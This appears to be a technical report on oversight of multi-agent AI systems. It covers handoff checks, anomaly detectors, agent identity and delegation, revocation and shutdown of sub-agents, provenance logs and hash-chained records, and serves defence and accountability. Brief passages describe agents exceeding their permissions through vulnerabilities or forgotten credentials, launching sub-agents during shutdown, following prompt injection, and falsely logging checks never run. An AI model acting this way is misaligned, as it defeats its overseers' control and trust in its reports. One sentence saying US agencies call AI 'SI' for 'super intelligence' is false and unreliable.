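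Barrak's headline result is that structured handoffs raised accuracy by as much as 36 points over pipelines that only passed answers along. The largest gain came from an all-Claude pipeline on programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. But 96% of Claude's first answers in the structured pipelines were already correct, compared with 54% when it answered alone. Most of the gain must therefore have arisen before any handoff, probably from a different prompt or answer format. On logic questions, structured handoffs changed accuracy by less than four points either way. The structured pipelines also cost two to three times as much as a single model.

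These studies suggest that later agents correct an error when they can work out the right answer themselves. A model can use its training to check a claim about photosynthesis or solve an exam question again from scratch, but it can't find X's price without opening X's page. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, a single agent that looked up documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain (around 0.8 against 0.77), though its hallucination score was worse. For company-specific facts, checking the source again is therefore more useful than having another agent read the text.

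### Questions and alarms at the handoff

A less demanding approach is to ask a question when a message looks doubtful. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) audited 824 logs and sorted the errors they found at handoffs. Of these errors, 37% were corrupted results, such as a wrong fact or unit, 29% were missing details, and 27% were names or references that no longer meant the same thing to both agents. In the remaining 7%, an agent had received a task it lacked the skills for.

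AgentAsk is a small model that reads each handoff and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say. It learns first by imitating a stronger model and then by trial and error, with penalties for unnecessary questions. If Planner wrote "500 from X", AgentAsk could ask Planner whether 500 meant boxes or pallets before Buyer placed the order.

AgentAsk raised the average scores of four frameworks by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points across five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. GPT-5 in the same role added 4.4 to 4.7 points but was much more expensive. In one framework, on school mathematics problems, AgentAsk increased running time by 8% and cost by about 5%, while GPT-5 increased them by 29% and 34%.

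A single question settled 83% of the cases of missing details but only 58% of the confused references. A case counted as settled if AgentAsk decided not to ask again, so these figures partly reflect its own judgement. The usefulness of asking also depends on what the sender knows. If AgentAsk asked Scout to confirm "X €12", Scout might reread its own note and say yes, even if the note was wrong.

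*Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes MASC, a system that detects unusual steps. MASC trains only on normal runs, so nobody has to label errors. It turns the task and the history so far into numbers that represent their meaning, uses them to predict the next step, and measures how far the actual step differs from the prediction. It also compares the step with a typical normal one, which helps early in a run, when there is little history. If the difference is too large, a separate agent rewrites the step before the others see it.

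A detector needs the history because faulty steps look ordinary in isolation. In one half of the Who&When benchmark, a collection of failed agent runs with labelled errors, the average faulty step was much closer to the average normal step than normal steps were to one another (0.25 against 1.45 on the researchers' scale). MASC improved on earlier detectors by up to 8.47% in AUC-ROC, which measures how reliably a detector ranks faulty steps above sound ones. When the researchers forced one agent to give misleading output, the group's score on a mathematics test fell by up to 51.9 points.

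MASC flags unusual messages, but an error can look normal. It would probably let "X €12" through, because that is exactly the kind of note Scout should write. A genuine price cut might look more suspicious.

### Where checks belong

Checking every message thoroughly takes a lot of computation and often adds little. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the strict setting used almost twice as many tokens as the balanced one and kept only one more output in a hundred clean. Thorough checks make more sense where an error would reach many agents or leave the system.

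An error in an early plan can spread widely because later work builds on the plan. Shen and colleagues found that many errors in the computer-generated half of Who&When fell within the first fifth of the run. Barrak also traces most lasting failures to the first agent, though this is partly a matter of definition, since his method counts a failure as the planner's whenever its wrong answer goes uncorrected. A checker should compare the plan with the principal's original request before other agents start work. If it sees only the planner's summary of the request, it may inherit the planner's misunderstanding.

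Writes to shared memory are worth checking because one stored error can reach many readers. In the simple model, one check at the write has the same average effect as separate checks by four readers, with a quarter as many checks. But if that one check misses an error, every reader is exposed to it, so the check should use evidence that the author didn't supply. Before accepting r3, the harness could have reopened X's page and compared the prices. That would have stopped the error before it reached the table, the decision, the order, the forecast and the summary.

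Actions outside the system need a final check because the company may not be able to undo them. Reid and colleagues note that a harness can include approval checkpoints, where an agent must wait for permission. Before Buyer's order goes out, the harness could compare the €6,000 that Planner expected to pay with the €10,500 that X is charging, and hold the order until someone explains the difference. This would prevent the bad purchase even if every earlier check had failed, but Reporter's forecast would still contain the wrong price.

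## Linking each agent to someone answerable

When a bad order passes every check, the company needs to know who allowed the agent to place it. *Principal attribution* means finding the person or organisation that answers for an agent's action. For Buyer's order r7, this requires reliable links from the order to the one running program that placed it, and from that program to whoever gave it permission.

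### Why a model name is not an identity

All five purchasing agents could run on the same model, so a log that names only the model doesn't show which one acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things people might mean by an agent's identity. The *model* is the trained artefact, and every copy of its weights has the same identity. The configured *agent* is the model with its instructions, tools and credentials, all of which can change. A *workload* is one running process, and thousands may share one configuration. A *delegated identity* describes what the agent may do on someone else's behalf.

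Suppose the company runs three copies of Buyer, and one crashes and restarts with new instructions. If all three use the same key, every order looks as if it came from one Buyer. An investigator can't tell which copy placed the wrong order, or whether the new instructions caused the mistake.

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Other agents use an employee's login. Services then often log the agent's actions as the employee's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. Keys also work for anyone who obtains them, and *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US standards agency NIST, reports that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

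### What an identifier must bind

A useful identifier connects an action to one running agent, the setup it ran with and the people behind it. Buyer's might look like this:

| Field | Buyer's value | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Buyer, copy 2, second start | Which copy acted, before or after a restart |
| Model and configuration version | Model version; instructions, version 14 | Whether a recent change came before the fault |
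| Operator | The company's IT department | Who can stop the agent |
| Principal | The company, through its head of purchasing | Who authorised the work |
| Task | Restocking order for 500 boxes | Whether the agent strayed from its job |
| Expiry | Noon today | Whether the identifier was still valid |

The operator and the principal may be different organisations. For example, if a software firm hosted Buyer, the firm could stop the agent, but the purchasing company would still have authorised the order.

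Standards bodies have not agreed on a list of fields. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* which details are essential and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for a single task. A company probably needs both a lasting name, to follow Buyer's performance over months, and a new identifier for each instance and task, to investigate a particular order.

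The fields are unreliable if any program can copy them into a message. Under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, an authority inspects a process and then issues it a short-lived certificate. This works well on machines the company controls, but South notes that an outside organisation usually can't see enough of those machines to rely on the inspection. The certificate also doesn't cover the behaviour of the model inside the process. It would stay valid even if a malicious web page redirected the agent through *prompt injection*, text that the model mistakes for an instruction.

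### Granting and narrowing permission

A *delegation chain* runs from the principal to each agent that receives part of the principal's authority. In the purchasing group, the head of purchasing authorises Planner to arrange one purchase, and Planner passes a narrower permission to Buyer.

| | Planner's permission | Buyer's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Choose a supplier and authorise one order | Place that order |
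| Supplier | X or Y | X only |
| Quantity | Up to 500 boxes | 500 boxes |
| Spending limit | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Passing it on | To Buyer only | Not allowed |
| Expiry | Friday evening | Noon today |

The first grant should name both the person and the agent. OAuth, the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an account, can do this with a *token*, a piece of data that the program presents with each request. The token's `sub` field identifies the user who gave permission, and its `act` field identifies the agent using it. South calls this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, where the agent appears as the user.

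At each handoff, the permission may shrink but must never grow. South describes two ways to enforce this. With OAuth Token Exchange, Planner asks a central server for a narrower token for Buyer. The server can apply company policy and withdraw permissions easily, but every handoff has to wait for it. With Macaroons and Biscuits, which are token formats, Planner can add restrictions itself without contacting the server. This suits loosely connected groups but makes it harder to cancel a token later.

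Tight limits can also catch mistakes. A cap 10% above the cost that Planner expected would have blocked Buyer's order. But the cap is based on the same price table as Planner's decision. If Scout had instead swapped the digits in Y's price and noted "Y €81", Planner would have chosen X at its true price of €21. The order would have matched the expected cost and passed the cap, and the company would still have paid €1,500 more than Y charges.

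If the harness records each handoff, an auditor can check whether an agent granted permissions beyond its own. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a record that lists who gave the permission, who received it, which actions it allows and when it expires. In the paper's example records, an agent whose token covers writing to a calendar gives a sub-agent permission to send email. The agent may hold another token that covers email, but an auditor would have to see that token before accepting the handoff.

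### Checking permission again before each action

A gateway between Buyer and the suppliers can check the permission when Buyer tries to place the order. The gateway queries a separate service, which decides whether this agent may take this action for this principal now. South recommends keeping that decision outside the agent, so that a misled model can't approve its own request. If Scout tried to use Buyer as a confused deputy, the gateway would find no permission for Scout's request. The order could still go through if Buyer attached an unused permission it held for the same order.

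An agent's permissions can change during a job, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz also propose a record of each change, with the old permissions, the new ones and its trigger. Read in order, these records show what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Asking a person at every check would be a mistake. NIST compares this to attackers flooding someone with login prompts until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. South suggests letting routine actions through automatically and asking a person about unusual ones. For example, the company might require approval for a new supplier or an unusually large order.

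### Revoking permission and stopping sub-agents

Suppose the head of purchasing notices the wrong price at 10:00 and withdraws Planner's permission, while Buyer holds a token valid until noon. If the gateway checks only Buyer's token, the order will still go through. To stop it, the gateway must also check the permissions that token depends on, or receive notice that Planner's is no longer valid.

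South calls revocation largely unsolved, especially when agents create narrower tokens without contacting a server, because the server may have no record of them. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify others of a withdrawn permission almost immediately, but only systems that support the framework will act on the message.

Limiting how many times a token can be used helps when the revocation message arrives late. An agent that places one order a minute could place 60 orders with a token that stays valid for an hour after revocation, but at most one if the token allows only a single order.

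Revocation also leaves the agent's account in place and may leave the program running. South therefore recommends *de-provisioning*: deleting the agent's identity, removing the agent from every connected system's access list, and transferring or shutting down whatever it owns. An agent can launch a new sub-agent during the shutdown, so the harness should block new launches before it revokes tokens and stops processes. It should then work through the start records until every sub-agent has confirmed it stopped.

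Sub-agents on outside services may never receive the stop command. Permissions that expire quickly unless the parent renews them provide a fallback. If Planner had to renew its price-watching sub-agent's permission every ten minutes, the sub-agent would lose its ability to buy within ten minutes of Planner's shutdown, though its process might keep running.

### From the agent to the person who answers for it

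For order r7, the delegation chain leads from Buyer to Planner, then to the head of purchasing and the company. Scout's note caused the bad decision, but Scout is not in the chain because it never authorised anything. To find the cause, an investigator has to follow the provenance graph from r7 back to r3. The two searches can end in different places, so the harness has to keep both kinds of link.

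An agent's identifier may also not be linked to anyone answerable for the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect models to tools, has allowed clients to register automatically and receive credentials. According to South, such open registration creates large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or organisation. The identifier then shows that two requests came from the same client, but not who is answerable for that client.

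Agents that serve several people pose a different problem. In one of South's scenarios, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a group chat and uses salary data that the other members are not allowed to see. Its token correctly identifies the finance chief, but someone else asked the question. A safe answer would use only data that everyone in the chat is allowed to see, and there is no standard method for working out which data that is.

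### Where standards exist and where they don't

Overall, South judges that existing standards work well when one organisation controls the agents and tools and the user is present. This is practitioners' judgement rather than a test result, but Otsuka and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing about 80 sources. They found that OAuth handles a single handoff well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several handoffs.

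| Job | Established standard | What still lacks an agreed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent limited access for one user | OAuth | Combining several users' permissions |
| Identify a running process | SPIFFE | Identity that outside organisations can verify, with model and configuration details |
| Narrow permission at one handoff | OAuth Token Exchange | Verifying a chain of several handoffs |
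| Withdraw permission | Token expiry; Shared Signals | Reaching every token derived from the original |
| Remove an account from connected systems | SCIM, which automates the management of user accounts | A format for agents, and removal that reaches their sub-agents |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on several of these gaps. Its *Transaction Tokens* draft would carry permissions through a series of calls and help narrow them along the way. Another draft would preserve the original user's identity when a request crosses into another organisation, and the WIMSE group is writing a general architecture for identifying workloads. All three were still drafts in May 2026.

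Proposals specific to AI agents are less advanced. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft is an individual proposal in its first version, and it will expire on 19 November 2026 unless they update it. AIMS, another individual proposal, covers an agent from creation to removal, but in April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found that its security sections were unfinished.

NIST is still developing its guidance. Its concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that is temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations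 and a practice guide. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still inviting comments on the project's scope (US agencies now use "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI).

### Privacy, exclusion and the limits of a valid credential

An identifier that helps an investigator can also help companies track people. If several services see the same identifier, they can combine their logs into a profile of the agent's user. Kuehlewind and Birkholz add that a full delegation chain reveals to outsiders who took part in a job and roughly how large it was. Supplier X could learn from the chain how the company organises its purchasing, and might use this in the next price negotiation.

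They suggest giving each service a different identifier, or replacing the chain with a code that only the originating company can decode. X would then know that the company is answerable for the order, but would not learn the identities of Planner or the head of purchasing. However, X would need the company's help to investigate a dispute. Encrypting the chain so that only a chosen auditor can read it would reduce that dependence, if both sides trust the auditor.

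South warns that registries of approved agents could create a two-tier web, in which identified agents get access while anonymous ones face restrictions. If each large vendor runs its own identity system, a small developer may need a separate registration for every service, and customers may find it hard to switch vendors. These effects are predicted rather than measured, but Otsuka and colleagues find that vendors' products already use incompatible credentials. A sensible compromise is to require identification for actions such as spending money or changing records, and to let anonymous agents read public pages. Websites with heavy automated traffic may still want to know who is reading.

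The hardest limit is that a valid credential shows who acted but doesn't show whether the action was right. Buyer was the correct agent, it had permission, and €10,500 was within its limit, so every check on r7 could pass. An agent may also exceed its permissions, even strict ones. NIST warns that an agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to connect permission more closely to what the user wanted. The user signs the original instruction, and a second signed record covers the specific purchase. If the head of purchasing had signed "buy 500 boxes from the cheaper supplier", an investigator could compare that with an order to X at €21 a box. But both signatures would be valid, so the investigator would also have to look up Y's price to find the mistake.

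## Recording what agents did and what they relied on

An investigator who wants to know why Planner chose the more expensive supplier has to see what Planner read, where that text came from and how it changed before it reached Planner. The harness must save this information while the agents work, because much of it is lost once the run ends.

### What to save at each point

| Point | What to save | What an investigator can then check |
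|---|---|---|
| Model call | The full input and output, the model and its settings | Whether Planner had Y's price in front of it |
| Tool call | The tool, each argument and its source, and the result | Where the quantity in an order came from |
| Memory read | The search, the entries found, their versions, and which ones reached the model | Whether an agent saw an outdated price |
| Memory write | The author, the sources, the kind of change (copy, summary or inference) and the version replaced | Whether a stored price came from a page or a guess |
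| Handoff | The message, any context sent with it, and the receiver's interpretation | Whether Buyer took "500" to mean boxes |
| Outside action | The exact request, the permission, the other side's reply and any deadline for cancelling | What supplier X actually received |

A typical log puts a tool call and its result on one line. Wang and colleagues split them into two linked records, because the call is an event and the result is content that later steps may rely on. If the result is wrong, someone can mark it as unusable without implying that the call was a mistake.

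The harness should also save what it found but didn't pass on. Suppose a memory search returns both of Scout's notes, and a filter drops the one about Y before Planner sees it. If the log held only the search results, a reader could conclude that Planner knew Y's price and ignored it.

### The full record for r5

Record r5 is the price table that Keeper wrote to shared memory. Its full record might look like this:

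| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record and format | r5, record format version 1 |
| Task | Restocking order for 500 boxes |
| Location | Shared memory, "box prices", version 8 |
| Content | "X €12, Y €18" |
| Separate claims | r5a: X charges €12 a box; r5b: Y charges €18 a box |
| Made by | Keeper, copy 1, with its model and configuration versions |
| Principal | The company, through its head of purchasing |
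| Step | Table update, 09:12:03 to 09:12:05 |
| Supplied to the step | r3, r4 and version 7 of the table |
| Keeper's own account | "Copied the latest prices from Scout's notes" |
| Checked against supplier pages | No |
| Access | Purchasing staff and the five agents |
| Delete the content after | 12 months |

The record also needs links, each with a note of where the link came from:

| Link | Where it came from |
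|---|---|
| The update used r3, r4 and version 7 | The harness's log |
| The update generated r5 | The harness's log |
| Version 8 replaced version 7 | The memory store's version history |
| r5a derives from r3, and r5b from r4 | Keeper's account, confirmed by comparing the texts |
| r3 supports r5a, and r4 supports r5b | A reviewer's judgement |

Every entry in both tables is accurate, although the price of X is wrong. The most useful field shows that nobody had checked the prices against the suppliers' pages. Planner's harness could block any large order based on a table with "No" in that field.

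### The nine relations

Wang and colleagues build their provenance graph from *evidence units* and *execution units*, connected by nine relations. Evidence units, such as pages, notes, messages and claims, have content that can be compared with other content. Execution units, such as model calls, tool calls and memory writes, are steps with an actor and a start and end time.

| Relation | Meaning | In the purchasing group |
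|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | Keeper's update used r3 and r4 |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The update generated r5 |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | r5 replaced the previous table |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | Scout's new notes triggered Keeper's update |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | Planner's choice of X depended on r5 |
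| Derive | One item's content is a reworking of another's | r5 derives from r3 and r4 |
| Support | One item's content, taken as true, justifies a claim or action | r4 supports "Y €18" in the table |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | r1 contradicts r3 |
| Invalidate | Newer evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable | A fresh look at X's page invalidates "X €12" |

Use, Generate and Derive have the same meanings as in the W3C model. Support and Contradict have no W3C counterpart, because the W3C model records how things came about and doesn't compare their content. The other four are stricter versions of W3C links.

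Trigger concerns whether a step happened, and Depend-on concerns how it went. If Planner reviews suppliers every Monday, r5 didn't trigger the review, but the choice of X still depended on it. X's original page, r1, contradicts the price in r5 but cannot invalidate it under the survey's definition because r1 is older than the table, so someone has to look at the page again and record what they find.

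The researchers kept a relation only if some practical question could not be answered without it and no other relation's test covered that question. They left open whether to add a relation linking an action to the policy that allowed it, and another recording who is responsible when agents delegate work. A company that wants to trace authority as well as evidence must therefore store its delegation chain alongside these nine relations.

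### Influence and support

Testing whether an item influenced a decision means asking what would have happened without it. A reader can check whether the item supports the decision by comparing the two texts, without knowing what any agent did.

The company had asked for the cheaper supplier. Suppose Planner chooses X because of a false entry in shared memory that Y delivered late last year. The entry caused the decision but wouldn't support it even if it were true, because a late delivery has no bearing on which supplier is cheaper.

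The wrong price in the table, by contrast, both influenced the decision and supports it, because buying from X would be the right choice if X really charged €12. Evidence can support a decision in this sense even if it is false. Scout's note r3 supports the table entry "X €12", and the entry supports the decision, but the whole chain rests on a misreading, so a reviewer has to follow the chain back to X's page to find the error.

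Once someone finds an error, influence links show which steps might have gone differently, and support links show which conclusions are still justified. A forecast that used the wrong price would need checking, but it might still hold if a signed quotation also supported it.

Wang and colleagues also define a reduced graph for checking evidence, which keeps only the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive relations. It adds a *candidate link* from an item to a claim when the item's content could have flowed into the claim through some step, but nobody has recorded whether the item supports or invalidates the claim. One such link would run from X's page r1 to "X €12" in the table, because Scout's reading used r1 and generated the note that Keeper copied. A reviewer who compared the two would find the swapped digits.

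Candidate links also produce false leads. For instance, if the price table were still in Planner's context, it would become a candidate source for the delivery note r10.

### How far to trust each link

The survey labels each link by whether it came from the harness's log, the agent's own statement, or a later judgement or test.

**Logged links** are the easiest to verify, because anyone with the log can reproduce them. They are good evidence that the harness gave r3 to Keeper, but not that Keeper relied on it. They may also be incomplete. For instance, if an agent opens a file through a general command-line tool, the harness may log the command but not the file's contents.

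**Stated links** are the weakest. A model's explanation of its reasoning is more text from the model, not a measurement of the computation behind its output. A model may act on a memory entry it never mentions. If Planner writes "I chose X because it is €6 cheaper", the record proves only that Planner gave this reason. One way to test the reason is to rerun the decision with equal prices. If Planner still picks X nearly every time, something else probably drove the choice.

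The sources an agent cites are still worth saving because they give a reviewer somewhere to start. The harness should store each citation separately from the reviewer's verdict on it. Otherwise nobody can count how often agents cite sources that don't support their claims, or leave out sources that do.

**Inferred links** vary the most in quality. For a Support link, a person or model must judge whether one text justifies another. Wang and colleagues want the judges to settle beforehand how strong the justification must be, and to report how often they agree. For a Depend-on link, an investigator can remove or change an item, rerun the step and see whether the result changes.

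Reruns provide better evidence than an explanation, but they take more work. A model may answer differently each time, so one rerun isn't enough. If Planner had ten items in its context, testing each one with five reruns would take 50 runs, plus a few with nothing changed for comparison. Removing one item at a time can also fail to show that Planner relied on information that appears in two items. If the table and an old summary both list X's price as €12, removing either one may not change the answer.

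The harness has to prepare for reruns by saving the exact inputs, the model version and every tool result. During a rerun, it can then replay the saved results instead of calling the tools again, which could order another 500 boxes.

Blame also has to be inferred. A log can show that Scout wrote r3, but not whether the company would have bought from Y if Scout had copied the price correctly, because that run never took place.

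### PROV-AGENT: one graph for agents and ordinary software

Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT to capture the part of this graph that software can log. Each tool an agent runs may draw on one or more model calls. For each call, PROV-AGENT records the prompt, the specific model and the response, which it attributes to the agent. It also records ordinary computing tasks, including the data they used and produced, where they ran and how much processing power they used. An investigator can therefore trace an agent's decision back through a simulation to the sensor reading that fed it.

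PROV-AGENT extends Flowcept, an open-source system that collects provenance records from different machines and combines them in one database while the work is running. Programmers mark each tool with a *decorator*, a line of code above the tool's function, and the system saves the tool's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the language model does the same for prompts and responses, and adds the model's name, provider and settings.

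This takes little code, but programmers have to remember to mark every tool. The first implementation also saved only an agent's ID and name, although the data model can hold more. The ID and name aren't enough to tell whether someone changed the agent's instructions shortly before a fault.

The researchers tried the system on a workflow that imitates the planned 3D-printing setup at Oak Ridge, and ran five example queries. One traced a decision back to the first input, and another retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. The queries about errors start after someone has noticed a faulty decision, so they help explain errors but don't detect them.

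PROV-AGENT's influence query has a weakness too. It follows use and generation links from one decision to the next, so it returns everything the first decision could have affected. In a print with thousands of layers, the result would include every later layer, even if the first decision made no difference to most of them. Narrowing the list would require reruns. Souza and colleagues also don't report how much storage the records need or how much they slow the work down.

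### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces as it runs. Its basic unit is the *span*, one timed operation such as a model call. Spans nest inside one another to form a trace, so an investigator can see that Planner's run included two model calls and a search.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out field names for an AI agent's ID, name and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered and the number of tokens used. The provider field may be wrong, because the logging software has to infer it and several companies' models can be reached through OpenAI's interface.

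This edition lists operations for creating and invoking agents, calling models, running tools and retrieving documents, but none for memory writes or handoffs. Later versions have added more, including conventions for MCP and an operation for running a whole workflow, and every release from v1.37 to v1.41 made changes (Greptime, 2026). In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked "Development" there and had no official release as of 21 August.

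PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, an unofficial extension to OpenTelemetry, includes fields for handoffs, such as their status. The status field would help find handoffs that failed outright, but a handoff that the receiving agent misread could still be marked "completed".

Frequent changes to the format make records harder to combine. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, and OpenTelemetry tells existing tools not to switch to the new names by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore store the same fact under different names, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other. Each record should include the version of the format it follows.

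| | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Basic structure | Data and activities joined by typed links | Timed operations nested in a trace |
| Prompts and responses | Saved by the model wrapper | Optional |
| Most useful for | Tracing which data fed a decision | Finding slow, failed or expensive steps |
| State of development | Research system with a preliminary trial | Draft conventions that are still changing |

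A company can use both. If it gives every saved item an ID and tags each span with the IDs of its inputs and outputs, it can build the Use and Generate links from ordinary OpenTelemetry traces. The links for support and dependence would still need a judge or a rerun.

### Whole messages or single claims

A link between whole messages is easy to record but imprecise. Reporter's weekly summary r9 might contain ten statements, only two of which rely on the wrong price. If r9 has a single link to the forecast, a reviewer has to recheck the whole summary. If each statement has its own link, the reviewer can correct those two and leave the rest.

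However, the work of checking claim-level links grows quickly. A summary with 20 claims, written from 30 notes, has 600 possible pairs of claim and source. One person would need ten hours to check them at a minute each. Candidate links don't reduce the number much if all 30 notes were in the model's context.

More detailed logging won't solve this either, because an ordinary log of steps already provides the Use and Generate links, and saving every token doesn't show whether a step depended on an item or whether the item supports a claim. When an auditor may need to reconstruct an agent's actions, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and using the rest of the budget for reruns and for judging carefully whether items support claims.

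The right level of detail also depends on what could go wrong. The survey suggests that checking claims afterwards may be enough for low-risk answers based on documents. For a tool that spends money, the harness should trace each argument before the call goes through. In Buyer's order, that means finding a source for the supplier, the quantity and the unit.

### Logging what the receiver understood

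Reid and colleagues recommend interpretation logging. To do this, Buyer could fill in a short form before acting, giving the item, supplier, quantity, unit, expected price and delivery date. The harness would save the form and compare it with the same fields in Planner's decision.

But Buyer could write "500 boxes" on the form and then order 500 pallets, so the harness should also log the arguments of the actual order directly and compare them with the form. A mismatch between Planner's decision and the form suggests a misunderstanding, while one between the form and the order suggests a fault in placing the order.

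Filling out a form for every message would be tedious and fill the log with text nobody reads. Forms make more sense when a handoff leads to spending, a write to shared memory, or an action that is hard to undo.

### The cost of storage and review

Much of the storage is taken up by repeated text, because an agent usually sends the model its whole history with each call. Suppose a run has 50 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Saving the full input every time takes 1,275,000 tokens. Saving each piece of text once, with a list of the pieces used in each call, takes about 50,000 tokens plus the lists.

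Reading the records is usually the bigger problem. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, those 50,000 tokens come to 37,500 words, or two and a half hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Splitting the log into smaller entries can make it harder to follow. OpenTelemetry used to log each message in a conversation as a separate event, but stopped because, as Greptime explains, long conversations produced so many small events that they were hard to search and connect.

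A provenance graph can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. To review the order r7, they need only r1 to r6, the records it derives from directly or indirectly, and can leave the forecast, the summary and the delivery note for later. The reduction is small with ten records but could be large with ten thousand, provided the links are accurate. If the harness links every step to everything in its context, nearly the whole run will appear relevant.

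### Private data in the log

A complete record may contain customers' details, confidential documents, passwords and long-term memories about particular people. Anyone who breaks into the log may learn more than from any single agent. OpenTelemetry therefore leaves out message text and system instructions unless someone opts in. With the default fields, an investigator could see that Planner called a model and how many tokens the call used, but not that Planner had read "X €12".

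Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less data, restricting access, removing names, encrypting records, setting deletion dates and disclosing only the parts a reader needs. The purchasing company could save supplier prices in full but replace a customer's name with a code. It should never log passwords or keys, because a reference to the credential is enough to identify which one an agent used.

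Different fields can have different deletion dates. The company might delete message text after a year but keep the links for longer, so that it could still find every order that relied on a particular page. The investigator would know that a step had used the page but could no longer read the text, so the company should keep the text at least as long as anyone is likely to dispute the order.

### How the survey chose its sources, and the gaps it found

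Wang and colleagues started with 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new that met their criteria. They didn't use a keyword search. A work qualified if it recorded, linked, restricted or tested the intermediate steps of a run, or if work that did so built directly on it. Of the 71 works they kept, 51 were peer-reviewed papers, 17 were preprints and three were standards or specifications.

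A different starting list might have led the researchers to different works. They screened the works together, without an independent second coder, and didn't record how many they rejected. They warn that a type of system may exist even if their tables don't include one. The preprints are also concentrated in monitoring, information-flow tracking and runtime enforcement, so the survey's conclusions are less secure in the areas where it finds the sharpest gaps.

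With those limits, the main finding is that few systems have all the parts an investigator needs. Systems that check claims against sources mostly cover retrieved documents, not memory or messages between agents. Systems that block unsafe tool calls can track where a value came from, but often don't judge whether the evidence supports a claim. All the surveyed memory systems at least partly support tracing writes and reads, but none has a full mechanism for handling conflicting entries or checking them against evidence.

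Benchmarks have similar gaps. None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence, through tools and memory, to the final answer and any repair, and none measures whether records help to repair a failed run. The researchers argue that more tasks of the current kind wouldn't help, because the field lacks labelled links and runs that others can replay.

There is also no agreed way to measure the quality of a record. Measuring completeness requires knowing what the log left out, which is practical only in test runs where a second harness logs everything. Accuracy is even harder to measure, because competent people can draw different graphs of the same run. For example, they may disagree about whether an unnecessary passage counts as a dependency.

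Checking whether the times make sense is easier because it needs no answer key. A company can search its own records for any item that an agent used after someone invalidated it. If the head of purchasing marked "X €12" as invalid at 10:00 and Reporter used it in a forecast at 10:30, the search would find it.

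## Protecting the record and joining it across organisations

A detailed record can still mislead an investigator if someone has falsified it. In the purchasing group, at least four parties could falsify the record, and each controls different parts of the system.

| Who | What they control | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | The text it writes | Buyer logs a price check that it never ran |
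| The operator | The harness, the log and usually the keys | The IT department deletes the entry showing that it had switched off the price check |
| A counterparty | Its own log and its replies | Supplier X claims that the order was for 500 pallets |
| An intruder | Whatever they have broken into | A thief deletes the entries that show how they got in |

Moving the log out of Buyer's reach would stop Buyer from editing it, but not the IT department.

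### Hashes and hash chains

SHA-256, a common way to compute a *hash*, or fingerprint, turns any input into 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the company gives an auditor the hash of X's saved page on Monday, the auditor can hash the page again on Friday to check whether it has changed.

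A *hash chain* protects a whole log. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, each entry has a sequence number, the previous entry's hash and a hash of its own, which covers the other two and the entry's content. The purchasing log might begin like this:

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r3: "X €12" | h1 = hash of (a fixed start value, 1, r3) |
| 2 | r4: "Y €18" | h2 = hash of (h1, 2, r4) |
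| 3 | r5: the price table | h3 = hash of (h2, 3, r5) |

If someone changes "€12" to "€21" in r3 to hide Scout's mistake, the content no longer matches h1. If they recompute h1, entry 2 no longer matches, and so on down the log. A program that recalculates the chain from the start will find the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash so that a false chain verifies. To expose this, the operator of aiAuthZ can copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. An outside copy of h3 reveals any later change to the first three entries. Newer entries are unprotected until the next copy, so an operator that copies the hash once an hour could still rewrite up to an hour of the log.

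A company can chain its records and still delete private data later. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a hash of each entry's text, so the company can erase the text and still verify the chain.

### Signatures

A *digital signature* shows who wrote an entry, which a hash can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If X signs a confirmation for 500 boxes, it can't credibly claim later that Buyer ordered pallets, unless someone stole its key.

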